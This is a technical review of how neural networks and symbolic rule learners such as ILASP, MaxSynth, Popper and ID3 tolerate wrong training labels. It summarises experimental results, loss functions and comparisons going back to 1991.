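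Early stopping means ending training near peak accuracy. The middle column shows that this can work without clean labels. The validation set, which is held back from training to compare epochs, also contained errors, but the epoch chosen with it was still nearly ideal. Random errors lower the measured accuracy of every epoch without changing their order much. However, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) points to cases where test error falls, rises and then falls again during training, so the first peak in accuracy is not always the best place to stop.

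Regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, slows memorisation but seldom prevents it. Zhang and colleagues' main network still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay, which keeps weights small. On clean labels, the same network scored 86% with no regularisation and 89% with weight decay and randomly cropped images, so regularisation helped, but the network worked well without it. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step, was the most effective regulariser against memorisation. It made random labels much harder to fit with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

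Most of the evidence suggests that making the network smaller does not help it tolerate wrong labels. Rolnick and colleagues found larger networks more robust. Arpit and colleagues found that the best results on MNIST required a larger network when some examples were noisy. They suggest that a large network can fit the bad examples without disturbing the rest, much as the private weights described above do. With random labels on CIFAR-10, however, they found no relation between size and accuracy.

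### Where the tolerance ends

A network trained on few examples can learn wrong labels as fast as it learns the shared pattern. With five dog photos, three labelled correctly and two incorrectly, the net push on the shared weight is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the push on each private weight. At a noise rate of 40%, there is also a 32% chance that most of the five labels are wrong, in which case the shared weight moves the wrong way. Rolnick's thresholds reflect the same problem on a larger scale.

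Averaging also fails when one wrong label is as common as the right one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 random labels for each correct one, using a parameter δ to set how strongly the errors favoured some wrong classes over others. At δ = 0 the errors were spread evenly, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level for evenly spread errors until δ came near 1. It depended on how far the correct label led the most common wrong one, and whether networks easily confuse the two classes made little difference.

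When errors follow the input, that margin differs from one input to the next, and it can vanish for some inputs while staying large for others. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure it with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

(probability of the label "dog" − ½) / (true probability of "dog" − ½),

or zero if the fraction is negative. Suppose that three photos all certainly show dogs. If annotators call the first a dog 90% of the time, its signal strength is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they call the second a dog 55% of the time, its strength is 0.1. If they call the third a dog 40% of the time, its strength is zero. Under random flips, the strength is 1 − 2η for every input, the same factor by which random errors shrink the push on the weights.

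Zhu and colleagues proved that more data does not help on inputs where the signal is too weak. If the signal is too weak on 10% of inputs, then in the worst case any learner that sees only the noisy labels will have an error rate at least 5 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier with two classes, and at least 9 points higher with ten. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) had already found a similar minimum excess error, proportional to the noise level. More data does help on the remaining inputs, but a learner needs more of it when the signal is weaker.

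More surprisingly, the same paper shows that in the worst case, almost no method does better than ignoring the errors and choosing the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. But this guarantee assumes that the set of possible classifiers is limited relative to the number of examples. It doesn't cover a network that can fit any labels, which will memorise the wrong ones too if it minimises its disagreements without restraint. The result therefore supports ignoring the errors when something else keeps the network from memorising.

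The medical results fit this analysis. With 50% random errors, accuracy at the best epoch was 94%, but with 50% errors that depended on the input, it was 77%. Many images share the false patterns in the second case, so the network learns them early and stopping sooner cannot remove them. The benchmark also tests input-dependent errors in 90% of labels. Only 10% of labels are then correct, and the eight wrong classes share the other 90%, so at least one wrong label is more common than the right one. In this setting, none of the eleven training methods tested on the tissue images exceeded 30% accuracy at any epoch.

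### Correcting for a known pattern of errors

A learner can overcome these limits if it has information beyond the noisy labels. Suppose annotators label 60% of wolf photos "dog" but never label a dog photo "wolf". An ordinary network will learn to call wolves dogs, since that is their more common label. Forward correction, a method from Patrini and colleagues, uses a table of how often each class receives each label. The network outputs the probability of each true class, and the table converts these into label probabilities, which training compares with the actual labels. If the network is certain that a photo shows a wolf, the table gives 40% "wolf" and 60% "dog", whereas certainty about a dog gives 100% "dog". Only the answer "wolf" predicts the mixture of labels found on wolf photos, so the network learns to recognize wolves even though most of their labels are wrong.

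The method needs this table, which is usually unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from the noisy data, assuming that each class has some unmistakable examples, and they identify this estimate as the bottleneck. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, instead use a small set of examples with reliable labels. They train a network on the noisy data, then average the label probabilities it predicts for the trusted dog examples to get the "dog" row of the table. They then train a second network with the correction.

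An experiment on CIFAR-10 used trusted labels for 5% of the training images, or 2,500. When the labels of each class were flipped to another class at rates from 0% to 100%, ordinary training had a test error of 53% over the whole range, compared with 39% for Patrini and colleagues' correction and 6.6% for the correction that used trusted labels. When errors were spread evenly over the classes, the trusted labels made little difference, and the two corrections had test errors of 9.0% and 9.1%.

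The same experiments show how much data networks need when every label is correct. A network trained on only the 2,500 trusted images had an error of 40%, and one trained on 12,500 had 17%. The trusted labels helped far more when used to estimate the errors in the other 47,500 images than when used as the whole training set. The approach assumes that errors depend mainly on the class, so that one table describes the label errors for all wolf images, but human mistakes often depend on the photo.

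### Results on real human errors

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, collected human labeling mistakes by paying workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three people labeled each CIFAR-10 image, and they were wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote cut the error rate to 9%.

All three workers agreed on 60% of images. If their mistakes had been independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes, they would have agreed on about 56%, and the vote would have cut the noise rate to about 6%. Instead, the workers tended to make the same mistakes on the same difficult images, and they confused trucks and cars especially often. In CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the most common label for images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. For those classes, averaging over more annotators of the same kind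 would make the network more confident in the wrong answer.

Networks trained in the ordinary way lose a lot of accuracy on these labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports a test accuracy of 85% with the majority-vote labels, 79% with the labels from one worker per image, and 62% with a deliberately bad set, which uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one and so has 40% of its labels wrong. On CIFAR-100, also with 40% of labels wrong, accuracy was 50%. Accuracy falls roughly in step with the noise rate, as one would expect from networks that memorise much of what they see.

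Many methods try to stop networks from memorizing wrong labels. Most of the recent ones look for examples that the network still gets wrong after several epochs, since these are probably mislabelled. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the underlying principle, that a label with a small error is probably correct, a cornerstone of a vast number of algorithms. However, a difficult example with a correct label looks the same as a mislabelled one, as *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) points out.

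In Co-teaching, two networks each select probably correct examples for the other. On the medical benchmark's tissue images, with 50% input-dependent errors, it finished at 87%, compared with 57% for ordinary training. The researchers had supplied the noise rate, which practitioners rarely know. On a set of skin images with 20% errors, in which some diseases are rare, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two diseases early in training, because rare diseases are hard to learn and their examples looked mislabelled. It never recognised either disease.

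The benchmark also tested ten methods on three collections with errors from real medical practice. One has only 1,600 training images of eyes, graded for diabetic damage by community health workers, with expert grades for the test. At its best epoch, ordinary training scored 61% there, higher than any of the ten methods. It was also ahead on a larger set of eye images, though by only half a point, and second on a set of chest X-rays. (These figures mix a hard task, uneven classes and, for the smallest set, very little data, so they do not show how much the wrong labels alone cost.)

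Best-epoch scores are optimistic, however, because finding the best epoch requires correct test labels. At the end of training, two methods that limit how closely the network fits doubtful labels beat ordinary training on all three collections. On the small set of eye images, the better of the two scored 56%, compared with 46% for ordinary training. A modified method introduced with the benchmark, which uses lower thresholds for rare classes, did slightly better still. Stopping early was less reliable than it was with artificial errors. On the chest X-rays, the epoch chosen with a noisy validation set scored 34%, compared with 37% for training to the end.

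Test labels contain errors too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. A network that learned the annotators' habitual mistakes would score higher on a test set with the same mistakes, so a study of label errors needs test labels from a more accurate source than the training labels.

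The strongest result that Zhu and colleagues report on the CIFAR human labels came from following their own advice to ignore the errors. They took a network that had already learned general visual features without any labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on top, using the noisy labels uncorrected. In 2024 this set the record on that benchmark. A linear classifier has too few weights to memorise much, and the features it uses were fixed before training on the noisy labels began.

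## Can a symbolic learner be built to tolerate errors?

A symbolic learner can penalize a rule for each label it gets wrong and weigh the total penalty against the rule's length, rather than require the rule to fit every label. Such learners date back to the 1980s. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues call the common criticism that inductive logic programming (ILP) cannot handle noisy data "unfounded" in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data* (2023).

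### From a requirement to a cost

Wrong labels were an early problem for decision trees. A tree-growing program picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the examples by it, and repeats this on each branch. If it continues until every branch holds only one class, it adds tests that serve only to isolate wrongly labelled examples. Suppose 20 healthy patients reach one branch, and one of them is labelled "ill" by mistake. If that patient is the only one aged 61 to 63, two age tests are enough to separate them from the rest. The tree then classifies as ill every new patient of that age who reaches that branch.

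Pruning removes such tests afterwards. In the simplest version, the program sets some examples aside before it grows the tree. Then, working up from the bottom, it replaces a group of tests with the majority label wherever this causes no extra mistakes on the examples set aside. Suppose ten of those patients reach the branch, all labelled healthy, and three are aged 61 to 63. The age tests get those three wrong and the label "healthy" gets none wrong, so the program removes the tests. CART, a tree-growing method from 1984, instead adds a penalty for each endpoint of the tree to the number of training errors. Isolating the mislabelled patient removes one error but adds two endpoints, so CART prunes those tests if the penalty per endpoint is more than half an error.

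FOIL (1990), Progol (1995) and Aleph (2001) brought similar trade-offs to ILP. Wahlig describes how Progol picks a positive example that no rule covers yet, writes the most specific rule that fits it, and loosens that rule to cover more positive examples. A noise setting limits how many negative examples the rule may wrongly cover. Aleph works much the same way and lets the user choose the scoring formula. Both Progol and Aleph need tuning, which is hard for a user who doesn't know how many labels are wrong.

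These systems add one rule at a time, so they can miss the best combination. For example, with twelve positive examples, three possible rules of equal length might cover examples 1 to 6, 7 to 12 and 3 to 10. A learner that always adds the best single rule starts with the third, because it covers eight examples. Each of the others then covers only two more. The learner either stops with four examples uncovered or uses all three rules, although the first two would cover all twelve examples.

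Systems like these also struggle to learn recursive programs and to invent new relations. Metagol and Popper could do both, but the programs they learned had to agree with every example. This is probably why Evans and Grefenstette described ILP as intolerant of errors, since their own tasks, such as "even", needed recursion.

Another approach is to keep a strict learner and vary the data. Hocquette and colleagues describe a version of Metagol that learns from random subsets of the examples and tests each resulting program on the rest. With 10% of labels wrong, a subset of five examples has a 59% chance of containing no errors, so a few attempts will almost certainly include an error-free one. With 50 examples the chance is only 0.5%. The method therefore depends on the learner needing very few examples, and the user must supply an estimate of the noise level.

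### Penalties on examples

ILASP is an ILP system that learns programs in a logic language whose rules can have exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are abnormal". Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, gave each example a penalty, which is either a positive whole number or infinity. A program's score is its length plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover, and ILASP returns a program with the lowest score in the whole hypothesis space. (Wahlig lists ILASP among the systems that cannot handle noise, which fits only its earlier versions.)

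If every penalty is infinite, ILASP is a consistent learner again. Users can also give infinite penalties to examples they have checked and finite ones to the rest. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses ILASP's penalties in this way to learn reward machines, small automata that specify when a trained agent earns a reward. *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) lists other uses, including event detection and natural language understanding.

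Law and colleagues tested the system on a task with deliberately wrong labels. It had to learn from up to 200 small graphs what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that some route visits every node once and returns to the start. With 20% of the labels wrong, its average accuracy on 1,000 new graphs reached well over 90%, although it needed more examples than it did with fewer wrong labels.

In another test, ILASP learned travellers' preferences from pairs of journeys. Its accuracy was again over 90% with 20% of the comparisons wrong, almost the same as with 5% wrong. This made the researchers suspect that the hypothesis space was so narrow that ILASP could hardly return a bad answer. When they raised the share of wrong comparisons to 40%, accuracy fell to just under 80%.

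The test of ILASP on car preferences comes closest to learning from few examples with real human errors. Sixty people each compared every pair of ten cars, and some contradicted themselves, so no set of preferences could fit all their answers. ILASP learned from one person's 36 comparisons of nine cars and predicted the comparisons involving the tenth with 86% accuracy. On an easier version, in which many test answers followed from the training answers, ILASP scored 88%, while earlier researchers had scored 75% with decision trees and 73% with Aleph.

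### Four bats and one mouse

MaxSynth, the system that Hocquette and colleagues built on Popper, uses a simple description length as its score:

score = literals in the program + false positives + false negatives

A false positive is a negative example that the program accepts, and a false negative is a positive example that it misses. MaxSynth tests many small rules, keeps those that cover at least one positive example even if they make mistakes, and passes them to a solver that finds the combination with the lowest score. This avoids the problem with adding rules one at a time.

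Suppose the task is to learn which animals fly, and all the flying animals in the data are birds except one bat. The rule "an animal flies if it is a bird" has two literals, the conclusion and one condition. It gets the bat wrong, so its literals plus errors total 2 + 1 = 3. Adding the rule "an animal flies if it is a mammal and has wings", which has three literals, removes the error but raises the total to 5. MaxSynth therefore keeps only the bird rule. With three bats, the two programs tie at 5. With four, the bird rule alone totals 6 and the longer program still totals 5, so MaxSynth adds the second rule.

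The score would have treated a mouse mislabeled as flying exactly like the single bat. A patch is worth adding only when it corrects more examples than it has literals. Patches for random errors rarely meet this condition, because the errors fall on unrelated animals and each would need its own patch. A patch for four mice marked as flying would meet it, since "an animal flies if it is a mouse" has only two literals. A learner using this score can therefore reject scattered errors but will learn errors that follow a pattern, as neural networks do.

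A learner that tolerates errors will also treat a rare but genuine exception as an error until it has seen enough cases. If bats make up 1% of the examples, it will take around 400 examples to include four bats, whereas a strict learner would have to account for the first one.

Hocquette and colleagues' results include a real case from a simple game called minimal decay. The correct program has one rule that sets a value to 5 when the player presses a button and another that lowers it by one when the player does nothing. Together the rules have eleven literals and fit all 54 examples. MaxSynth instead returned a five-literal program that got two positive examples wrong, because its score of 7 (five literals plus two errors) was lower than the correct program's 11. Its accuracy on new examples was 75%, compared with 100% for Popper, although every training label was correct. The five-literal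 program was most likely the button rule alone. If so, adding the second rule, which has six literals, would have lowered the score only if the data had included at least seven examples of the value going down, instead of two.

A user who knows that the rare cases matter can raise their penalties. Law and colleagues did this in a task where ILASP had to learn from video data when two people start or stop meeting. Of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, only 22 involved a change. The researchers gave each of these a penalty of 100, since with a penalty of 1 ILASP would probably have treated all 22 as noise and returned an empty program.

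MaxSynth's score does worst on very small training sets. Popper learned "has a short car with two wheels" from four trains, two of them eastbound. That rule scores 4 because it has four literals, while an empty program scores 2 because it misses two trains. Lower is better, so the score favours the empty program. The "even" task, with eleven numbers, is also just too small. Its rules take six literals even in a compact form, and an empty program also scores 6 because it misses all six even numbers. To beat an empty program, a rule must cover more positive examples than it has literals, which rules out the one- and two-example learning that ILP is known for.

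Higher penalties solve this problem but bring back overfitting. Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (*Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, 2026) used FastLAS2, a system related to ILASP that lets users define their own scores, to learn rules that explain the symbols on Italian forecast maps. Each uncovered example added a penalty of 1,000 and each condition in a rule added only 1 or 2, so covering one more example would have justified hundreds of extra conditions. The rules scored about 84% on the days used to learn them and 57% on other days. The high penalty was probably not the only cause of this gap, because the data covered only 70 days and converting weather maps into logical facts loses detail.

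### How MaxSynth copes with wrong labels

Hocquette and colleagues compared MaxSynth with Popper and Aleph when 0%, 10% and 20% of the training labels were wrong. Each system had 20 minutes per task, and the researchers repeated every test ten times. The table shows accuracy on new examples. A score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task | Examples | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
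| Scoring in rock-paper-scissors | 464 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 63, 59 | 100, 73, 50 |
| Rules of a coin game | 2,544 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 54, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Zendo, a game of guessing a hidden rule | 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 64, 58 | 100, 65, 60 |
| Dropping the first *k* items of a list | 200 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 54, 54 | 55, 50, 50 |
| Minimal decay | 54 | 75, 65, 58 | 100, 76, 68 | 100, 85, 73 |

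The wrong labels did not hurt MaxSynth on the first four tasks. On rock-paper-scissors, it still scored over 90% with 30% of the labels wrong, while Popper and Aleph scored below 55%. Popper did badly because it accepts no false positives, so it returned programs that covered only a fraction of the positive examples. Aleph usually overfitted because its default score ignores rule length.

The experiments covered 42 tasks, counting each noise level separately. MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of them and significantly less accurate on four. But on minimal decay, the task with the fewest examples in the study, MaxSynth did worse than both rivals at every noise level.

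The study also used four real datasets on properties of possible Alzheimer's drugs, where the noise rate is unknown. MaxSynth scored between 63% and 76%, higher than Popper on all four. Aleph did better than MaxSynth on toxicity, with 83% against 74%.

These results contradict the claim that symbolic learners need clean data. But they come from tasks with a short correct program in the hypothesis space, random errors, and usually a hundred or more examples. They don't show that a system can learn from five examples when one of them is wrong.

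### Measuring rules and errors in bits

MaxSynth's score penalizes one literal as much as one error, which is convenient but arbitrary. Sharma and colleagues replace it with a minimum message length, based on the message needed to send the examples to someone who knows the background facts. The message contains the rule, then the examples given that rule, and the best rule makes the whole message shortest. Something with probability P takes −log₂ P bits to send, so more probable things take fewer bits.

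They illustrate this with the numbers 0 to 9 and the relations "prime", "even" and "odd". The examples label 2 and 5 as positive and 3 as negative, and the candidate rule is "positive if prime". Sending it takes 17.5 bits:

- Naming the relation "prime" takes 2 bits, because about a quarter of the background facts use it.
- Stating how reliable the rule is takes 6.5 bits.
- Stating how many of the examples the rule covers takes 3.6 bits.
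- Saying which three of the four primes are in the data takes 2 bits.
- Sending the three labels takes 3.4 bits. With the rule's reliability put at 88%, each label it gets right takes about 0.2 bits, and the one it gets wrong takes about 3.

This score works on some data where MaxSynth's fails. If all the examples are positive, MaxSynth's score picks the rule "everything is positive", because it has one literal and no errors. With such a rule, the two-part message has to be long to specify which of all the possible examples are in the data. The message also uses shorter codes for widely used relations, which favours general rules when there is little evidence.

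Sharma and colleagues compared the two scores on 30 datasets and found no significant difference in accuracy overall. They also found none after adding 10% to 50% noise, and they suspect this is because their settings assumed too few errors. With few examples, the new score was significantly more accurate at all eight training sizes, from 1 to 500 examples. The largest gain, 6.8 ± 2.4 percentage points, came with a single example. Removing the preference for general relations lowered accuracy from one example by about as much, but made no significant difference at larger sizes.

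The researchers added noise by giving a share of the examples random labels, positive or negative. About half of those labels stayed correct, so 50% noise means only about 25% wrong labels. Most of the tests involved no real search. For each task, they generated 10,000 random programs and selected the one that each score ranked highest. This compares the scores fairly but gives little evidence of how a complete learner would perform. The researchers tested small training sets and noise separately, so the gain from one example is not evidence that a learner can learn from one example that may be wrong.

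### The right cost depends on the errors

How much should an error cost? Handa and Rinard (2021), in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, derive an answer from probability. They assume that a hidden program produces the correct outputs and that a "noise source" corrupts some of them before the learner sees them. The probability that a candidate is the hidden program is then proportional to its probability before any data, multiplied by the probability that the noise source would turn its outputs into the recorded ones. Maximising this product is the same as minimising

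−log P(program) − log P(recorded outputs given the program's outputs)

The second term is the best possible loss, or penalty for errors. On average, no other loss leads the learner to the right program more often.

If the labels are certain to be correct, a disagreement between program and label has probability zero and would take infinitely many bits to encode, so a learner that allows no errors is right for clean data. If labels flip at random with probability η, each disagreement takes log₂((1 − η)/η) more bits to encode than an agreement. That is 6.6 bits at a noise rate of 1%, 2 bits at 20% and 0.6 bits at 40%. If an extra rule takes 10 bits to state, the learner should add it when it removes at least two disagreements at 1% noise, six at 20% and eighteen at 40%. A fixed trade-off between errors and program size, like MaxSynth's, cannot be right for all three noise rates.

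The same formula handles errors that depend on the class, as when annotators label 60% of wolves "dog" but never label a dog "wolf". On 100 wolves, a learner that counts disagreements with the labels would call them all dogs, because that gives 40 disagreements and the correct rule gives 60. Handa and Rinard's loss is infinite for calling them all dogs, because a dog never gets the label "wolf", and about 97 bits for the correct rule. Like forward correction in neural networks, this loss requires a table of how often each class receives each label.

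The choice of loss matters even more when the output is text. Suppose the noise source sometimes deletes a letter, so that "learning" becomes "learnng". Counting this output only as wrong discards most of the information in it. In earlier experiments that Handa and Rinard discuss, a loss designed for single deletions led to the correct program even when every example was corrupted. A loss designed for substituted letters is infinite for any output of the wrong length, so it could not tolerate any deletions. Handa and Rinard prove that with this loss the learner never settles on the right program, however much data it has. An edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted, substituted and swapped letters, works for both kinds of error, though it tolerated fewer deletions than the specialised loss. It is a sensible choice when people type the examples, since more than 80% of misspellings are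 a single edit of this kind.

No loss function can distinguish two programs if the errors erase every difference between their outputs. For example, if one program puts "a" in front of a word, another puts "b" there, and the noise source always deletes the first letter, the recorded outputs are identical. Handa and Rinard prove that, given enough data, a learner will find the right program if the inputs reveal the differences between programs and the errors do not hide them. When the noise source is uncertain, they average over the possible sources, weighting each by its probability.

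### What tolerance costs in computing time

A clean example can eliminate huge numbers of programs at once, but a doubtful one only adds to their scores, so the learner has to keep considering many of them. If a four-literal program misses three positive examples and wrongly accepts ten negative ones, a strict learner such as Popper would discard every broader program and every narrower one.

MaxSynth cannot do this, since a broader program might recover the three missing examples and a narrower one might remove the ten false positives. But a broader program can correct at most three errors, so MaxSynth discards only broader programs with more than seven literals. A narrower program can correct at most ten, so it discards only narrower programs with more than fourteen.

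This weaker pruning still shortens the search considerably. On minimal decay with 10% of labels wrong, it cut the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136 and the time from 109 seconds to 2. On one Zendo task with 20% wrong, it cut the time from 766 seconds to 118, which is still more than double the 48 seconds the task took with clean labels. On the coin game, wrong labels added only about six seconds to a 138-second run.

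A learner that tolerates errors isn't always slower than one that doesn't. With clean labels, MaxSynth was significantly faster than Popper on 7 of 12 tasks, partly because it can accept a shorter program and stop searching sooner. It also often finds the best program long before it can prove that nothing is better. On the toxicity data, it found the best program after 13 seconds but needed 48 to prove it. Wahlig's noise-tolerant version of Popper, however, was slower than the original, and Hocquette and colleagues found that it could learn only small programs.

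On clean data, an earlier version of ILASP started with no examples, found the shortest program that fit the examples it had so far, added one that the program got wrong, and repeated this until the program got none wrong. It usually needed only a small share of the examples. When examples may be mislabeled, each has a finite penalty for getting it wrong. One example's penalty seldom justifies an extra rule, so the system had to add many similar examples before their combined penalties outweighed the rule's length. The 2018 version works out which other examples a program must also fail if it fails a given one, and counts all their penalties together.

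With this change, ILASP took about 60 seconds on average to learn journey preferences from 200 comparisons, 20% of them wrong. On the video task it took 576 seconds, compared with 107 for OLED, a system that revises its rules as it reads the examples and is not guaranteed to find the best program. ILASP's rules had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.84, against 0.79 for OLED's. On the task of splitting sentences into phrases, ILASP took 2 to 7 minutes with 100 examples and 15 to 27 minutes with 500.

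Law and colleagues proved that, at least for rules without variables, penalties do not make it harder in the worst case to check a solution or to decide whether one exists. The size of the hypothesis space is often a bigger limitation. ILASP lists every possible rule before it starts, and Hocquette and colleagues estimate that the coin game would require a list of 10¹⁵ rules. Santi and colleagues had to simplify their weather facts because several versions of the task needed more than 128 GB of memory. The final version finished its five rounds of training and testing in about half an hour.

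More accurate scores can also make the search harder. Sharma and colleagues built a learner that searches with an approximate version of their message length, but they had no pruning rules designed for it. The learner is much less efficient than MaxSynth, stops after 1,000 seconds, and is not guaranteed to find the best program.

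## How do the two compare on the same data?

MaxSynth's results show that a rule learner can cope with wrong labels, and Rolnick's show the same for a neural network, but the two studies used different data. Researchers have to train both kinds of learner on the same data to find out which needs fewer examples or tolerates more errors, and they have done so since the late 1980s.

### Five datasets in 1991

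Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991), in *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, compared three learners. ID3 grows decision trees. The perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the class with the highest score. The third learner was a network with one hidden layer, trained by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each weight in a layered network. They split each dataset randomly ten times, each time training on two thirds of the examples and testing on the rest.

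| Task | Classes | Examples | ID3 | Perceptron | Network with hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 17 | 289 | 89.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Chess endgames | 2 | 591 | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Hearing disorders | 24 | 226 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| Heart disease | 2 | 296 | 71.2% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Pronouncing the letter A | 18 | 444 | 63.1% | 57.2% | 66.4% |
| Geometric mean | | | 78.5% | 73.8% | 82.2% |

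The network with a hidden layer had the best average, but its lead over ID3 was statistically significant only on soybeans and heart disease. It also took about 150 times as long to train.

Heart disease was the only dataset with numerical inputs. ID3 has to turn each number into yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 55, and this may explain its poor score. But when Weiss and Kapouleas (1989) compared decision trees with networks on four datasets containing numbers, the trees did better on two.

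The perceptron did surprisingly well for such a simple learner. It could separate the soybean and hearing classes perfectly in all ten training sets, so a weighted sum of the inputs was enough. Shavlik and colleagues suspect this was because people had carefully chosen the inputs to bring out the differences between classes. All three learners therefore started from descriptions that already contained a lot of human knowledge, much like the background knowledge in ILP. Comparing them on such data gives little evidence about learning from raw images or sound.

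### Which learner did better with few examples?

The researchers also trained each learner on increasing amounts of the training data. Both networks beat ID3 on small samples of the soybean and pronunciation data, the network with a hidden layer beat it at every sample size on heart disease, and the learners differed little on chess and hearing disorders. These results do not support the common claim that ID3 does better when examples are scarce.

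Shavlik and colleagues suggest that the preference for simple rules was the cause. When a branch of a tree covers only two or three examples, one or two tests are enough to separate them from the rest, and the simplest such tests are often too general. With 17 soybean diseases, a sample of 50 cases contains about three examples of each, so nearly every branch is of this kind. Preferring simple rules reduces the number of examples needed when the true rule is simple, but identifying a soybean disease depends on many weak signs.

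Fisher and McKusick (1989) had found the opposite in *An Empirical Comparison of ID3 and Back-Propagation*, where ID3 did better on fairly small training sets and the network overtook it as the sets grew. Shavlik and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the two teams trained their networks. Fisher and McKusick updated the weights once for each new example, whereas Shavlik and colleagues repeated the same examples until the network had learned almost all of them.

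Training the network on the soybean data took 158 passes on average. With about 190 training examples, that is roughly 30,000 updates, while a single pass gives only 190. After 190 small updates, a network may still be close to its random starting weights. So part of the network's apparent need for more data was a need for more training on the same data.

### A noise test that was mostly about inputs

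Claims about noise often start from the same study, but it provides little evidence about wrong labels because it corrupted the inputs as well. Shavlik and colleagues changed each input value to another legal value with probability *p*, and each training label to a different class with the same probability. They corrupted the test inputs at the same rate but left the test labels correct.

ID3 did best on hearing disorders, and the network with a hidden layer did best on soybeans and chess. On heart disease and pronunciation, ID3 and the network lost accuracy at about the same rate. Overall, the network had a slight advantage. Fisher and McKusick had found that networks did better than ID3 under noise every time.

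Because each example has many inputs and only one label, most of the corrupted values were inputs. At a noise rate of 10%, an average of 3.6 of a chess position's 36 inputs are wrong and only about 2% of positions have a fully correct description, while 90% of the labels are still right. The learners ranked the same way when the researchers corrupted only the inputs. The researchers did not test corrupting only the labels.

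They also attribute the network's advantage to how it uses its inputs. A decision tree checks one input at a time, so a wrong value near the top can send an example down the wrong branch. A network adds up evidence from all its inputs, so one wrong value matters less. This advantage is different from the averaging over examples that cancels wrong labels.

The two learners also had unequal protection against errors. ID3's pruning stopped a branch growing when no further test improved its predictions by a statistically significant amount. The network trained until it got 99.5% of its training examples right or had made 5,000 passes through them, so it could memorise wrong labels. The researchers noted that pruning the finished tree might work better than stopping branches early.

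Pruning could also reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment on English pronunciation, ID3 predicted 26 features of each sound instead of naming the sound. It got 49% of the test sounds right with pruning and 62% without. English spelling has many real exceptions that affect few words, and a statistical test on a small branch cannot distinguish them from errors.

Networks were fragile with this output format too. At 10% noise, three networks that differed only in their random starting weights scored between 27% and 44%. At 25% noise, they scored between 0.1% and 19%. When the networks had one output per sound, the starting weights made little difference.

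### When the rule does not fit the language

The largest gaps between the two kinds of learner usually come from the form of the true rule. Shavlik and colleagues point out that trees, logic rules and networks with enough hidden units can all represent any function of a fixed set of yes-or-no inputs. They differ in which functions they can represent simply. "At least five of these ten conditions hold" is easy for a network, which can count the conditions that hold and compare the total with a threshold. Written as logic rules with no way to count, it needs 252 alternatives, one for each choice of five conditions.

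Fisher and McKusick found that networks beat ID3 on artificial tasks of this type. Shavlik and colleagues think the type of task also explains a result on real data. Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) trained both learners on only 106 examples to recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The network reached 92% accuracy and ID3 reached 82%. A promoter works if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, so it is natural to describe it by counting.

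*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) provides a more controlled test. It reports results from about two dozen learning programs on three artificial tasks. Each task concerns robots with six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether the robot smiles, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. The test set contains all 432 possible robots with correct labels.

- **Matching shapes:** a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape, or if its jacket is red. The training set has 124 robots with correct labels.
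- **Counting:** a robot belongs if exactly two of its six attributes have the first value on their lists (a round head, a round body, a smile, a sword, a red jacket or a tie). The training set has 169 robots with correct labels.
- **Wrong labels:** a robot belongs if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. The training set has 122 robots, and six of them have the wrong label.

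The table shows accuracy for a selection of the programs.

| Learner | Matching shapes | Counting | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQ17-DCI (rules, invents new attributes) | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |
| AQ17-HCI (rules, invents new attributes) | 100% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Assistant Professional (pruned decision trees) | 100% | 81.3% | 100% |
| mFOIL (ILP) | 100% | 69.2% | 100% |
| CN2 (ordered list of rules) | 100% | 69.0% | 89.1% |
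| ID3 (decision trees) | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| CLASSWEB (clustering, best of three settings) | 71.8% | 64.8% | 85.4% |
| Backpropagation | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Backpropagation with weight decay | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Cascade correlation (network that adds hidden units as it learns) | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Always giving the commoner answer | 50% | 67.1% | 52.8% |

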